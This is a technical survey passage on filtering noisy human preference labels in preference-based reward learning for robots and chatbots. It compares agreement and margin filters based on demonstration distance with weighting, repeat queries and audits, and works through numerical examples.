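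Suppose 500 pairs are similar and 500 are clearly different, and the distance misorders 40% of the similar pairs and 10% of the others. People mislabel 300 pairs, either through random errors, which affect 30% of each kind, or through similarity errors, which affect 50% of the similar pairs and 10% of the others. The results below assume that the margin filter removes exactly the similar pairs and that human and distance errors are otherwise independent.

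| Rule | Random errors: kept | Random errors: accuracy | Similarity errors: kept | Similarity errors: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 70% | 1,000 | 70% |
| Agreement | 600 | 88% | 660 | 84% |
| Margin | 500 | 70% | 500 | 90% |
| Combined | 330 | 95% | 410 | 99% |

A test with only random label flips would make the margin filter look useless, although it works well when people mislabel similar pairs. Random flips also slightly overstate how well the agreement filter works.

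One experiment in the same study supports the margin filter indirectly. Li, Kethireddy and Das added similarity noise to the two-legged walking task and had RIME ignore the labels on the most similar pairs. Removing as many pairs as there were wrong labels consistently beat plain RIME. Removing half of all pairs also helped when 30% or 40% of the labels were wrong. However, they knew what kind of noise they had added, which nobody knows about human labels. They also measured the distance between the two trajectories directly, which a margin filter based on demonstrations doesn't do.

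An agreement filter can't catch a labeller's errors when its distance measure makes the same ones, so a thorough test should also include errors that depend on the features the distance uses. For instance, the scripted teacher could prefer whichever trajectory ends with the arm nearer the handle, whether or not the drawer is open.

### The controls a distance filter needs

A good result for a filtered system has several possible explanations, and each of these comparisons checks one of them.

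| Comparison | What it checks |
|---|---|
| All the labels, with no filter | Whether filtering is better than doing nothing |
| The same number of labels, picked at random | Whether it matters which labels the filter keeps |
| A reward learned from the demonstrations alone | Whether the human labels add anything |
| Fewer, worse or irrelevant demonstrations | How much the filter depends on good ones |

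Researchers often compare a filter with unfiltered learning. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, which does not filter labels, and Huang and colleagues compared TREND with both. The comparison also showed that RIME did worse than PEBBLE on the hammer task. RIME's low returns alone would not have shown this, because they could have come from more harmful noise.

Comparisons with a random discard are much rarer. Of the filters for preference labels described so far, only Lin and colleagues' chatbot filter seems to have been tested this way. The random set should also have the same mix of small and large distance gaps as the filtered set. An agreement filter tends to keep easy pairs, so without this matching, a difference in results could come from the kind of pairs rather than the accuracy of their labels.

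The comparison with demonstrations alone matters because the demonstrations may account for most of the agent's performance. One useful version trains a reward model on the same pairs, labelled by distance instead of by people. Another trains the agent to imitate the demonstrations directly. The study of search-based preference weighting included direct imitation and rewards based on distance alone, but its method doesn't filter labels. Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same demonstrations as TREND, so TREND didn't win only because it had them, but they didn't show how well an agent would have done with the demonstrations and no labels.

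For the last comparison, a tester could cut the number of demonstrations to one, use attempts that stop halfway, or use a demonstrator with a different strategy. A demonstration of an unrelated task makes a good placebo. With that demonstration, the distance should order pairs about as well as chance, and an agreement filter should keep roughly half of the labels without making them more accurate. If the agent still improves, the cause is something other than the filter's ability to select accurate labels. Huang and colleagues compared one demonstration with none on the button task, and Dong and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations used for distance rewards, but neither experiment used demonstrations to filter labels.

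A filter should also beat methods that limit the harm from wrong labels without discarding any. One candidate is the Soft-TAC loss by Muslimani, Du and colleagues. For a pair in which the person preferred A, the loss is

1 − tanh(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep it is. When the model strongly disagrees with a label, the curve is almost flat, so the label has little effect, unlike with ordinary cross-entropy.

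For very large α, wrong labels provably don't change which reward function is best, provided that every pair is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly and the model can represent a reward function that orders all pairs correctly. Margin noise violates the first condition on every pair it selects. On 148 hand-labelled pairs from the spacecraft task, agents hit the landing pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

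### Testing on real people

Unlike scripted teachers, people don't have a known goal. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms from 2012 to 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors. In their own study, eight people rated clips of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. This makes the benchmark reward a doubtful standard for judging whether human labels are correct.

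An alternative is to show people some of the same pairs again later, with the sides swapped. If someone makes independent slips on 10% of pairs, the two answers will differ on 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The repeats can also test a filter. If an agreement filter's distance is wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the slips, people should change about 35% of the discarded labels and 12% of the kept ones. If the two rates are the same, the filter isn't finding slips. If people nearly always repeat the answers it discards, it is probably removing sincere judgements, or mistakes they make every time.

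Expert review can help separate these last two cases. An expert looks at a random sample of kept and discarded pairs, without seeing the original label or the distance, and may call a pair a tie. If the expert judges 69 of 100 discarded labels correct, the true share among all discarded labels is probably between 60% and 78%. The expert should not be the person who gave the demonstrations, because that person would probably favour behaviour like their own. Showing the original labeller the pairs on which they and the expert disagree also helps, because the labeller can say whether they missed something or wanted something else.

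As a final check, the tester can set aside a random sample of human comparisons before filtering and calculate TAC on it for every version of the reward model. Testing on pairs that passed the filter would be circular, because the filter has already removed the labels that contradict the distance. If the labellers may have different goals, the tester can calculate TAC separately for each one.

These held-out labels contain errors too, which makes good and bad reward models look more alike. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly will agree with 66% of the labels, and one that orders 80% correctly will agree with 62%. With 200 held-out pairs, chance typically moves each figure by about three points. Taking the majority of three independent answers per pair would widen the gap between the two models from four points to nearly six.

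## When does being closer to the demonstrations not mean being better?

Filtering labels by distance to the demonstrations assumes that the closer of two trajectories is better by the labeller's own standard. One test is to have careful labellers compare a sample of pairs, then count how often their ordering is the opposite of the one given by distance.

The assumption doesn't have to hold for every pair, because scattered exceptions only make an agreement filter less accurate. The exceptions do more harm if they all involve the same kind of behaviour. Suppose the distance misorders all 100 pairs in which one arm opens the drawer in a way nobody demonstrated, and people label 90 of those pairs correctly. The filter discards the 90 correct labels and keeps the 10 mistakes, so for that behaviour the reward model learns the opposite of what people want.

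*Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (2026) uses the transport distance from expert trajectories to detect when a robot is failing, which works as long as failures lie farther from those trajectories than successes do. Filtering preference labels is more demanding, because the distance must also correctly order two successes or two failures.

### Good solutions that nobody demonstrated

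A robot can open a drawer by gripping the handle or by hooking one finger over it. If the demonstrator always gripped, a robot that grips the handle but opens the drawer only halfway may be closer to the demonstrations than one that hooks the handle and opens the drawer fully. Something similar happened in Ibarz and colleagues' Breakout experiment, where the demonstrator never sent the ball behind the wall.

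Measuring the distance to the nearest demonstration fixes this only if someone has demonstrated both methods. As an alternative to pooling, Zhu and colleagues describe a method that compares each trajectory with the *barycentre* of the demonstrations, a kind of average that takes distances into account. They report that it improved imitation when the demonstrations were diverse.

But a barycentre can lie where no good solution does. In the earlier example of a gripper on a line, one demonstration visits 0, 1 and 2, and the other visits 0, −1 and −2. Their barycentre consists of −1, 0 and 1. A gripper that never moves is closer to it, at distance 0.82, than an exact copy of either demonstration, at distance 1.

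### Agents that beat the demonstrator

No trajectory can be closer to a demonstration than an exact copy, so ranking by distance can't place an improvement above the original. Yet in 2019, Brown and colleagues' T-REX outscored its best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Q\*bert, the agent learned to score repeatedly by making an enemy jump off the edge, which no demonstration had shown.

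T-REX also learned to control simulated running robots from ranked demonstrations by half-trained agents. The table shows how far each robot travelled.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Cheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| Cheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| One-legged hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
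| One-legged hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| One-legged hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Four-legged ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Four-legged ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Trained on recordings of novice human players, T-REX outscored the best player in three of five games. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000 points to the best player's 4,210. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which both involve mazes and several goals at once.

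Suppose the cheetah run of 89.9 were the only demonstration and distance travelled the only feature. The run of 143.4 would then be 53.5 away and the run of 45.0 only 44.9 away. A person who preferred the faster run would be right, but an agreement filter would discard their label because the slower run is closer to the demonstration.

However, a better trajectory can also be close to the demonstrations. From the slowest cheetah demonstrations, T-REX learned much the same crawling gait but moved faster. A distance that compares only joint angles might barely reflect the change, while one that includes speed would. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a single imperfect demonstration of 99 steps to train a robot to insert a plug, and the trained robot needed 54 steps. If it had followed the same path at an even, faster pace, plain transport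 would have given it a distance near zero, but a measure that matches step numbers would not.

T-REX also shows that an agent can surpass the demonstrator without any labels on better behaviour. Its reward model was trained only on the demonstrations, but in five of the Atari games its scores were also accurate for play much better than the demonstrator's. So losing the correct labels on such behaviour needn't hold the agent back, but training on the mistaken ones that the filter keeps could.

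### Features people ignore, and details that decide success

Suppose one robot arm approaches a drawer handle 5 cm higher than the demonstrator did for the first 30 of 50 steps, then grips the handle and opens the drawer 20 cm. Another arm follows the demonstrator's path exactly for 30 steps, but its gripper is 1 cm short for the last 20, so it misses the handle and the drawer stays shut. A person would prefer the first attempt. But if the distance is the average gap between gripper positions at each step, the first attempt is 3 cm from the demonstration and the second only 0.4 cm. Adding the drawer's opening as a feature corrects the order only if that feature has enough weight.

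Huey and colleagues saw signs of this problem with ORCA, their measure of ordered progress. When they slowed the demonstrations down, the agents that failed had usually copied the general motion but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that the distance between images depends more on the robot's arm than on those details. Zhu and colleagues likewise write that transport produces misleading rewards mainly because of a poorly chosen cost between states and weak alignment in time.

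### Short segments and flawed demonstrations

Measuring the distance between a short segment and a whole demonstration can favour the wrong stage of the task. Suppose a demonstration opens a drawer from 0 to 20 cm in steps of 2 cm, and the drawer's opening is the only feature. Under plain transport, a segment in which the drawer stays fully open and one in which it stays shut are each 10 cm from the demonstration. A segment in which it stays half open is only 5.5 cm away, because half open is the middle of the demonstration's range. The filter would therefore discard a correct label that ranks fully open above half open. Matching each segment with its closest piece of the demonstration avoids this bias but ignores progress, so it is safer to compare only segments from the same stage.

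The demonstrations may also be flawed. Huey and colleagues describe a video in which the robot pauses for a long time before picking up a tool. Suppose a demonstrator hesitates on the line and visits 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. An attempt that visits 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2 finishes promptly, but its distance under plain transport is 0.8. An attempt that visits 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 copies the hesitation and never finishes, but its distance is only 0.2.

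Zhu and colleagues recommend partial transport for incomplete or poor demonstrations, because it can leave some states unmatched. But it leaves out the states that are hardest to match, which may be the ones that matter. If it moves only two thirds of the weight, the gripper that visits positions 0, 1 and 1 gets a distance of zero from the demonstration that visits 0, 1 and 2, because the calculation drops position 2, which the gripper never reached.

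A demonstration can also be competent but wrong for the person giving the labels. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm learned three tasks by imitating 100 demonstrations of each, which covered several ways of doing the task. It often picked up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, but the user wanted it held by the edge. The robot did what the user wanted in only 20% to 40% of attempts, depending on the task. If some demonstrators squeezed the bag, squeezing is very close to the nearest demonstration, and a filter would not help the user rule it out.

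### Causal confusion in learned rewards

A reward model can also rely on the wrong features, even when every label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks, using 52,326 comparisons per task labelled from a known reward. The models ordered nearly all test pairs correctly, but agents trained on them did badly.

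| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, rather than moving it closer to the mouth. The agent therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the agent folded its arm and spun. The test pairs didn't reveal these faults because they came from the same kind of data as the training pairs.

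A fixed demonstration distance avoids this failure because it doesn't learn from the labels, so it can't pick up accidental patterns in them. It also increases as the spoon moves behind the head, because no demonstrator put the spoon there. However, it includes every feature it is given, even those irrelevant to the preference, such as joint speed in the reaching task.

A distance also can't reflect anything missing from the features used to compute it. In another feeding experiment, agents succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food and 4% when they didn't. Without that information, the agents brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A distance based on the same incomplete features could rank an empty spoon as highly as a full one.

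Filtering by distance can also introduce a false pattern into the labels. Suppose the demonstrator always tilted the gripper, though people don't care about the tilt. In each of 1,000 pairs, the gripper is tilted in only one option, and that option is the better one in half the pairs. People label 70% of pairs correctly, whether or not the tilted option is better. Distance to the demonstrations orders 95% of pairs correctly when the tilted option is better but only 65% when it is worse, or 80% overall.

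| | All labels | Labels kept by an agreement filter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 | 620 |
| Correct | 70% | 90% |
| Preferred arm is tilted | 50% | 62% |

The labels kept after filtering are much more accurate, but tilt now predicts them, which it didn't do before filtering. A reward model trained on them could therefore learn to reward tilting.

Tien and colleagues also found that noisy labels made the agents much worse, which is an argument for filtering. But agents did much worse even with a teacher who made no errors and only skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Lee and colleagues had found that skipping helped a four-legged walker. The agent in Lee and colleagues' experiments kept producing new pairs to label, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed dataset, which may explain the difference.

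### Fitting the distance to people first

The best reply to most of these objections is to learn from people which differences matter before measuring any distances. *Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning* (RAPL), which Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, introduced, does this for video:

1. A person ranks three videos of a task from best to worst.
2. A network turns every image into a list of 32 numbers.
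3. The method computes the transport distance from the best video to each of the other two.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the middle video ends up closer to the best one than the worst video does.

If d(best, middle) and d(best, worst) are the two distances, training maximises

exp(−d(best, middle)) / [exp(−d(best, middle)) + exp(−d(best, worst))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of rewards. If the middle video is at distance 1 from the best video, and the worst video is at distance 2, the value is 73%.

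Training therefore pushes the embedding towards making the filter's assumption true. If people rank both gripping and hooking the handle above failing to open the drawer, videos of gripping and hooking should move closer together. A tilt that people ignore should affect the distance less. After training, the method scores a new attempt by its transport distance to the closest of ten demonstrations.

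RAPL adjusts only the last layer of a network already trained on photographs, so it can't recover details that the earlier layers lost. It also can't correct how it ranks whole videos if the demonstrations show what the person dislikes.

In the 2023 experiments, a program ranked the videos using a known reward. In the main robot task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, the arm trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as with the true reward. The alternatives, including transport with other embeddings and a reward model trained directly on the same 150 rankings, reached at most about 10% in the same training time. With 25 rankings, RAPL reached about 45%.

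Tian and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between each method's reward and the true reward over the course of 100 videos. For RAPL, it was between 0.47 and 0.61 in three settings, one of which used a different robot arm from the one in the ranked videos. For transport with three standard embeddings not tuned for the task, it was between −0.17 and 0.12. These correlations compare moments within a video, whereas a filter must rank whole trajectories, but they are still a strong reason to check a general-purpose image embedding before using it.

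The 2024 extension tested RAPL with a real person and a real robot. The user ranked 20 sets of videos for each task, and RAPL used its distances to produce 200 more rankings, which trained the robot's policy. The table shows the share of 15 test attempts that the user judged good.

| Training | Cup by its handle | Fork by its handle | Chip bag by its edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
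| 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transport, untuned video embedding (R3M) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

With 15 attempts per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so RAPL and the 100 human rankings did about equally well. But Tian and colleagues used the distances to create labels, not to check them, and they don't report how often RAPL's rankings agreed with the user's.

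### Training the distance on the labels it will check

RAPL needs human rankings, and those can be wrong too. The 2023 paper leaves robustness to noisy feedback for future work. If the distance is trained on the same labels it later filters, the check is partly circular. In the extreme case, the network fits every label, including the wrong ones, so the distance agrees with all of them and the filter removes nothing. RAPL is unlikely to fit every label because it trains only one layer, but its distance would still agree with the wrong labels more often than a distance trained without them.

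Splitting the labels in half helps with random mistakes. Each half trains a distance that filters the other half. If people err on 30% of pairs and the distance is independently wrong on 25% of the pairs it hasn't seen, the filter keeps 60% of the labels, and 87.5% of those are correct. But splitting doesn't help with a mistake that most labellers share. If they prefer an arm that moves a lot to one that slowly opens the drawer, both halves train the network to treat arms that move a lot as similar to good ones, and the filter keeps the wrong labels.

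A small set of careful rankings from other people would be a better basis for the distance. RAPL's results suggest that a few dozen rankings could be enough for one task, which would leave time to show each set of videos to several people and let them discuss disagreements. These people should judge by the same standard as the main group, or the filter would just replace the demonstrator's preferences with theirs.

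## What is lost when comparisons are discarded?

An agreement filter deletes every human judgement that contradicts the distance. The labels that remain may be more accurate than the full set, but they can't show where the distance is wrong.

### Why the kept labels can't correct the distance

Let D be the demonstration distance, and give every trajectory the reward R = −D. The filter keeps a label only if the gap is positive, so for every kept pair

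R(preferred) − R(rejected) = D(rejected) − D(preferred) = gap > 0

The negative distance R therefore orders every kept pair as the person did. Multiplying R by a positive constant c preserves this order. The cross-entropy loss on each pair is then log(1 + exp(−c × gap)), where gap is the difference in R between the pair's two members, and it approaches zero as c grows. No other reward function can do better on the kept labels. The same proof applies to the combined filter, because it keeps only some of the labels that pass an agreement filter.

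Because the filter keeps only pairs whose human label agrees with the distance, someone could erase the human labels from the filtered dataset, relabel the pairs by distance, and get the same dataset back. People influence only which pairs remain. That influence can still be useful, because their disagreements with the distance remove many of the pairs it misorders, so the retained labels can be more accurate than the distance alone. But the filter deletes those pairs without correcting them, so the reward model has to infer the right order from other pairs. If it simply learns the distance, no label in its training data will contradict it.

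Several reward functions may order the kept pairs correctly, possibly including the one the person has in mind. The learned reward depends on the network and the pairs, so the proof doesn't mean that training must reproduce the distance.

A test on filtered pairs can't reveal the problem either, because the negative distance scores 100% on them. On unfiltered pairs, its ranking matches the human label at the same rate that the filter keeps labels, which was 62% in the earlier example where people erred on 30% of pairs and the distance on 20%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) shows a similar effect in classifiers for hateful posts. Their overall accuracy was about 69%, but it was around 80% on posts where annotators agreed and below 58% on the rest. Testing only on the agreed posts would have overstated their overall accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

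### One valid objection among five drawer pairs

Suppose we measure how far a drawer opens and how fast it moves in each attempt to open it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The demonstrator yanked the drawer fully open, which is 1 on both scales. An attempt's demonstration distance is its straight-line distance from that point.

| Attempt | Opening | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, fully open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
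| Quick, half open | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slow, fully open | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stays shut | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The person who labels the pairs keeps glasses in the drawer. They want it open, prefer a slow pull, and make no mistakes.

| Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, fully open | Stays shut | 1.41 | Keeps |
| Quick, half open | Stays shut | 0.91 | Keeps |
| Slow, fully open | Stays shut | 0.61 | Keeps |
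| Quick, fully open | Quick, half open | 0.50 | Keeps |
| Slow, fully open | Quick, fully open | −0.80 | Discards |

Let the reward be the opening plus w times the speed. The four kept labels fit any w above −0.5, so w could penalize speed slightly or reward it by any amount. The discarded label requires w to be below zero.

Training on the four kept labels would favour speed, because the faster drawer is preferred in three of those pairs and the speeds are equal in the fourth. If the model starts with no weight on either feature, gradient descent can only increase the weight on speed, and the robot learns to yank the drawer. Training on all five labels eventually makes that weight negative, because the discarded label is the only evidence against speed.

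### What a margin filter loses

A margin filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep the objection, because the size of its gap is 0.8. It would drop the two labels with gaps of 0.61 and 0.50, but the remaining three imply both answers under this simple reward.

A margin filter discards comparisons between trajectories that are about equally far from the demonstrations, even when one is clearly better. For example, a quick attempt that opens a drawer only a fifth of the way and a slow attempt that opens it fully are both at distance 0.8 from the demonstration. Almost anyone could say which is better, but the difference between their distances is zero, so the filter drops the label at any threshold.

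A fixed threshold also discards more pairs as the agent improves. If early attempts are spread evenly over distances from 0 to 1.4, a threshold of 0.3 removes 38% of random pairs. Once all attempts lie between 0 and 0.4, it removes 94%. By then most attempts open the drawer, and people's remaining preferences are about how well the arm does it. The filter removes most of these comparisons. Dropping a fixed share of pairs instead limits the number lost, but it still removes the pairs with the most similar distances first.

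### When people want different things

With several labellers, an agreement filter can favour one group's preferences over another's. Suppose 70% of labels come from people who like a quick pull and 30% from people who like a slow one, and the demonstrator pulled quickly. Of 1,000 pairs, 200 compare a quick full opening with a slow one. On the other 800, all labellers agree, and the distance gives the opposite ranking for a tenth of the pairs.

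The filter keeps 92% of the majority's labels and 72% of the minority's. It deletes all 60 labels that favour the slow pull, so a preference that 70% of people held now looks unanimous. If the demonstrator had pulled slowly, the filter would have kept those 60 labels and deleted the majority's 140. The outcome depends on the demonstrator's style, not on how many people hold each view. If the dataset records who gave each label, comparing retention rates between people can show whether the filter removes some people's labels more than others'.

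Keeping every label doesn't protect a minority if a single reward model is fitted to all the labels. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, simulated users of a kitchen robot, some of whom wanted it to open the microwave and others to move the kettle. A single reward model predicted their choices correctly 50% of the time. If the two groups are equally large and every comparison is between the two goals, filtering the labels by demonstrations of opening the microwave would make such a model right for all the microwave users and wrong for all the kettle users. Its average accuracy would still be 50%, so the change would not show up in the average.

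Their own method describes each comparison by the difference between the preferred and the rejected trajectory, finds the few directions in which these differences vary most, and uses a new user's answers to weight each direction. In the two-goal kitchen, it predicted choices 90% of the time without labeller identities and 100% of the time with them. Policies succeeded 27% of the time with the single reward model, 33% with the anonymous version and 83% with the version given labeller identities. Filtering a new user's answers by distance would defeat the purpose, because it would make every user look more like the demonstrator.

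Kim and colleagues keep a few representative reward models instead of one for everyone or one per person. Their method assigns each user to the model that best fits that user's labels, retrains each model mainly on the users assigned to it, and repeats. They tested it with 30 scripted users on four simulated running and walking tasks. Three or five reward models generally served the worst-off 30% of users better than a single pooled model or separate individual models did. This mostly held when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Pooling the labels of similar people averages out mistakes without discarding anyone's dissenting labels, although the method has not been tested with real people.

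Kim and Choi point out that even with an accurate reward model for each person, some people can still get poor behaviour because their rewards are harder for an agent to learn from. They first trained policies for users with easier rewards, then used those policies as starting points for users with harder ones. On one running task with 12 scripted users, this gave an average satisfaction of 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

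### A safety preference that everyone shares

People with different goals may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. If a trajectory has L steps and the personal part is never larger than r per step in either direction, they require

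K > 2 × L × r

With 50 steps and r = 1, the penalty must exceed 100. A single unsafe step then outweighs any difference in personal reward, so everyone prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited labels from these people also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, even though they disagree about everything else.

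An agreement filter removes this guarantee. If a quick pull is unsafe because of the glasses, and the demonstrator pulled quickly, the filter deletes labels that favour the slow pull even when every labeller gives them. If the demonstrations are safe and the features capture the danger, the filter could instead help by removing labels that favour unsafe behaviour by mistake. This would be valuable because randomly flipped labels in Lin and Brown's experiments led to more safety violations while barely affecting task performance.

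The same paper gives a condition under which one group's preferences determine the whole learned ranking. With ten trajectories, a group that supplies more than 90% of the data is certain to determine the ranking. 60% is enough if, in that group's ranking, at least five other trajectories lie between the two in every disputed pair. In tests where one goal had ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still ranked safe behaviour first but overrated behaviour that served the majority's goal. An agreement filter can create such an imbalance even when the crowd is balanced, because it deletes one side's labels on the disputed pairs.

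### How the loss grows during online training

With a fixed dataset, anyone who has stored the discarded labels can put them back. Restoring them is harder when the agent gathers its own data, because errors in the reward affect which trajectories people see later, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* points out.

In the drawer example, the filter deletes labels that favour a slow pull, so the reward model learns to score quick pulls higher and the agent pulls slowly less often. If 20% of its attempts are slow at first, 32% of random pairs compare a slow attempt with a quick one. Once only 1% are slow, 2% of pairs do. Switching the filter off at that point has little effect, because people see very few pairs in which they could prefer a slow pull.

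One remedy is to keep some comparisons independent of the current agent. A comparison method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) samples up to 200 trajectories per round from the current policy and adds others from a fixed reference policy. It then collects preferences on the pairs for which the predictions of several reward models differ most. Stored slow pulls could serve as the reference here, but some of the pairs should be chosen at random. Reward models trained on the same filtered labels may all score quick pulls above slow ones, in which case the method would never select the pair that could correct them.

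### The case for keeping everything

The main argument for discarding comparisons is that wrong labels can ruin training, as they did for PEBBLE on the button task. The argument for keeping them all is that random errors cancel out when there are enough labels.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this on a much larger scale with chatbot answers. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The large model's scores for the chosen answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In a second set of runs, the researchers drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The scores still followed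 the same kind of curve, though slightly less closely.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that reward models for chatbots tolerate a lot of random error. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 84% to 76% when half of the training labels were arbitrary, and to 53%, close to chance, when all of them were.

The curve that Aouad and colleagues found is very flat. Discarding a random half of the 300,000 comparisons would lose only about a tenth of the improvement gained after the first 600. This weakens the case both for and against filtering. When labels are plentiful, losing half of them does little harm, so the effect of filtering depends on which labels it removes.

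The result also depends on the kind of noise. Under Bradley-Terry noise, errors fall mostly on close pairs, and the better answer always has more than a 50% chance of winning. Aouad and colleagues' proof relies on this. It scores each answer by its share of wins against many others, which becomes reliable as comparisons are added. A mistake that most labellers share doesn't average out, and more labels only make the wrong order more certain.

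Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put the two kinds of error into one formula. An agent learns over K rounds from M sources of labels, all meant to reflect a single goal. Let ω limit how far each source's choice probabilities depart from those of an ideal judge, added up over all rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the reward that the agent misses in total is at most

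√(K/M) + ω

With K = 10,000 and ω = 50, increasing the number of sources from one to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10, but the second stays at 50. Shi and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least order ω in the worst case. Their method reaches this bound by weighting comparisons, whereas treating every label as unbiased can lead to regret as high as ω√K, or 5,000 in this example.

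An agreement filter adds a systematic error wherever distance to the demonstrations ranks a pair incorrectly. It keeps only the incorrect labels for those pairs, so collecting more labels and filtering them the same way can't correct the ranking.

### Weighting, asking again and auditing

Giving less weight to labels that contradict the distance, rather than discarding them, preserves some of the evidence that the distance is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 pairs that the distance misorders, an agreement filter left only the ten wrong labels. If contradicted labels instead count with weight v, the 90 correct labels outweigh the ten wrong ones when 90v > 10, or v is above about 0.11. If people are right on only 70 of the pairs, v must exceed about 0.43.

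Giving contradicted labels less weight leaves in more slips than discarding them does. In the example with 1,000 labels, counting the 380 contradicted ones at half weight makes 78% of the total weight correct, compared with 70% with no filter and 90% with the agreement filter. An algorithm can also learn the weights. For chatbot comparisons, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) found that learned weights separated flipped labels from correct ones fairly well when 20% or 30% were flipped at random, but the two groups overlapped more at 40%.

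Asking people to repeat the contradicted comparisons takes little time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so one person could repeat all 380 in about 20 to 30 minutes. If someone accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, an answer they give twice is what they meant about 99% of the time. Such a label should stay in the dataset even if the distance contradicts it. It is best to repeat the comparison on another day, because *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during annotation distort labels systematically, and two answers from the same sitting could share that distortion.

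Asking other people is less decisive. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how annotators label sexism in Arabic, cites earlier evidence from language tasks that disagreement persists as more ratings are collected and isn't only noise. If ten more people answer and the slow pull still gets 30% of the votes, the extra votes reflect a difference in taste, which a majority label would erase again.

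An audit needs fewer answers but doesn't fix anything by itself. If one kind of valid objection makes up 5% of the discarded labels, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example 95% of the time. A single example is easy to dismiss as a slip, so it helps to sort all the discarded labels by labeller and by what differs between the two clips. Sixty discarded labels that all favour a slow pull and come from the same three people don't look like scattered mistakes. The auditor can then ask those three people what they were judging, and restore all sixty labels if they say it was the glasses.
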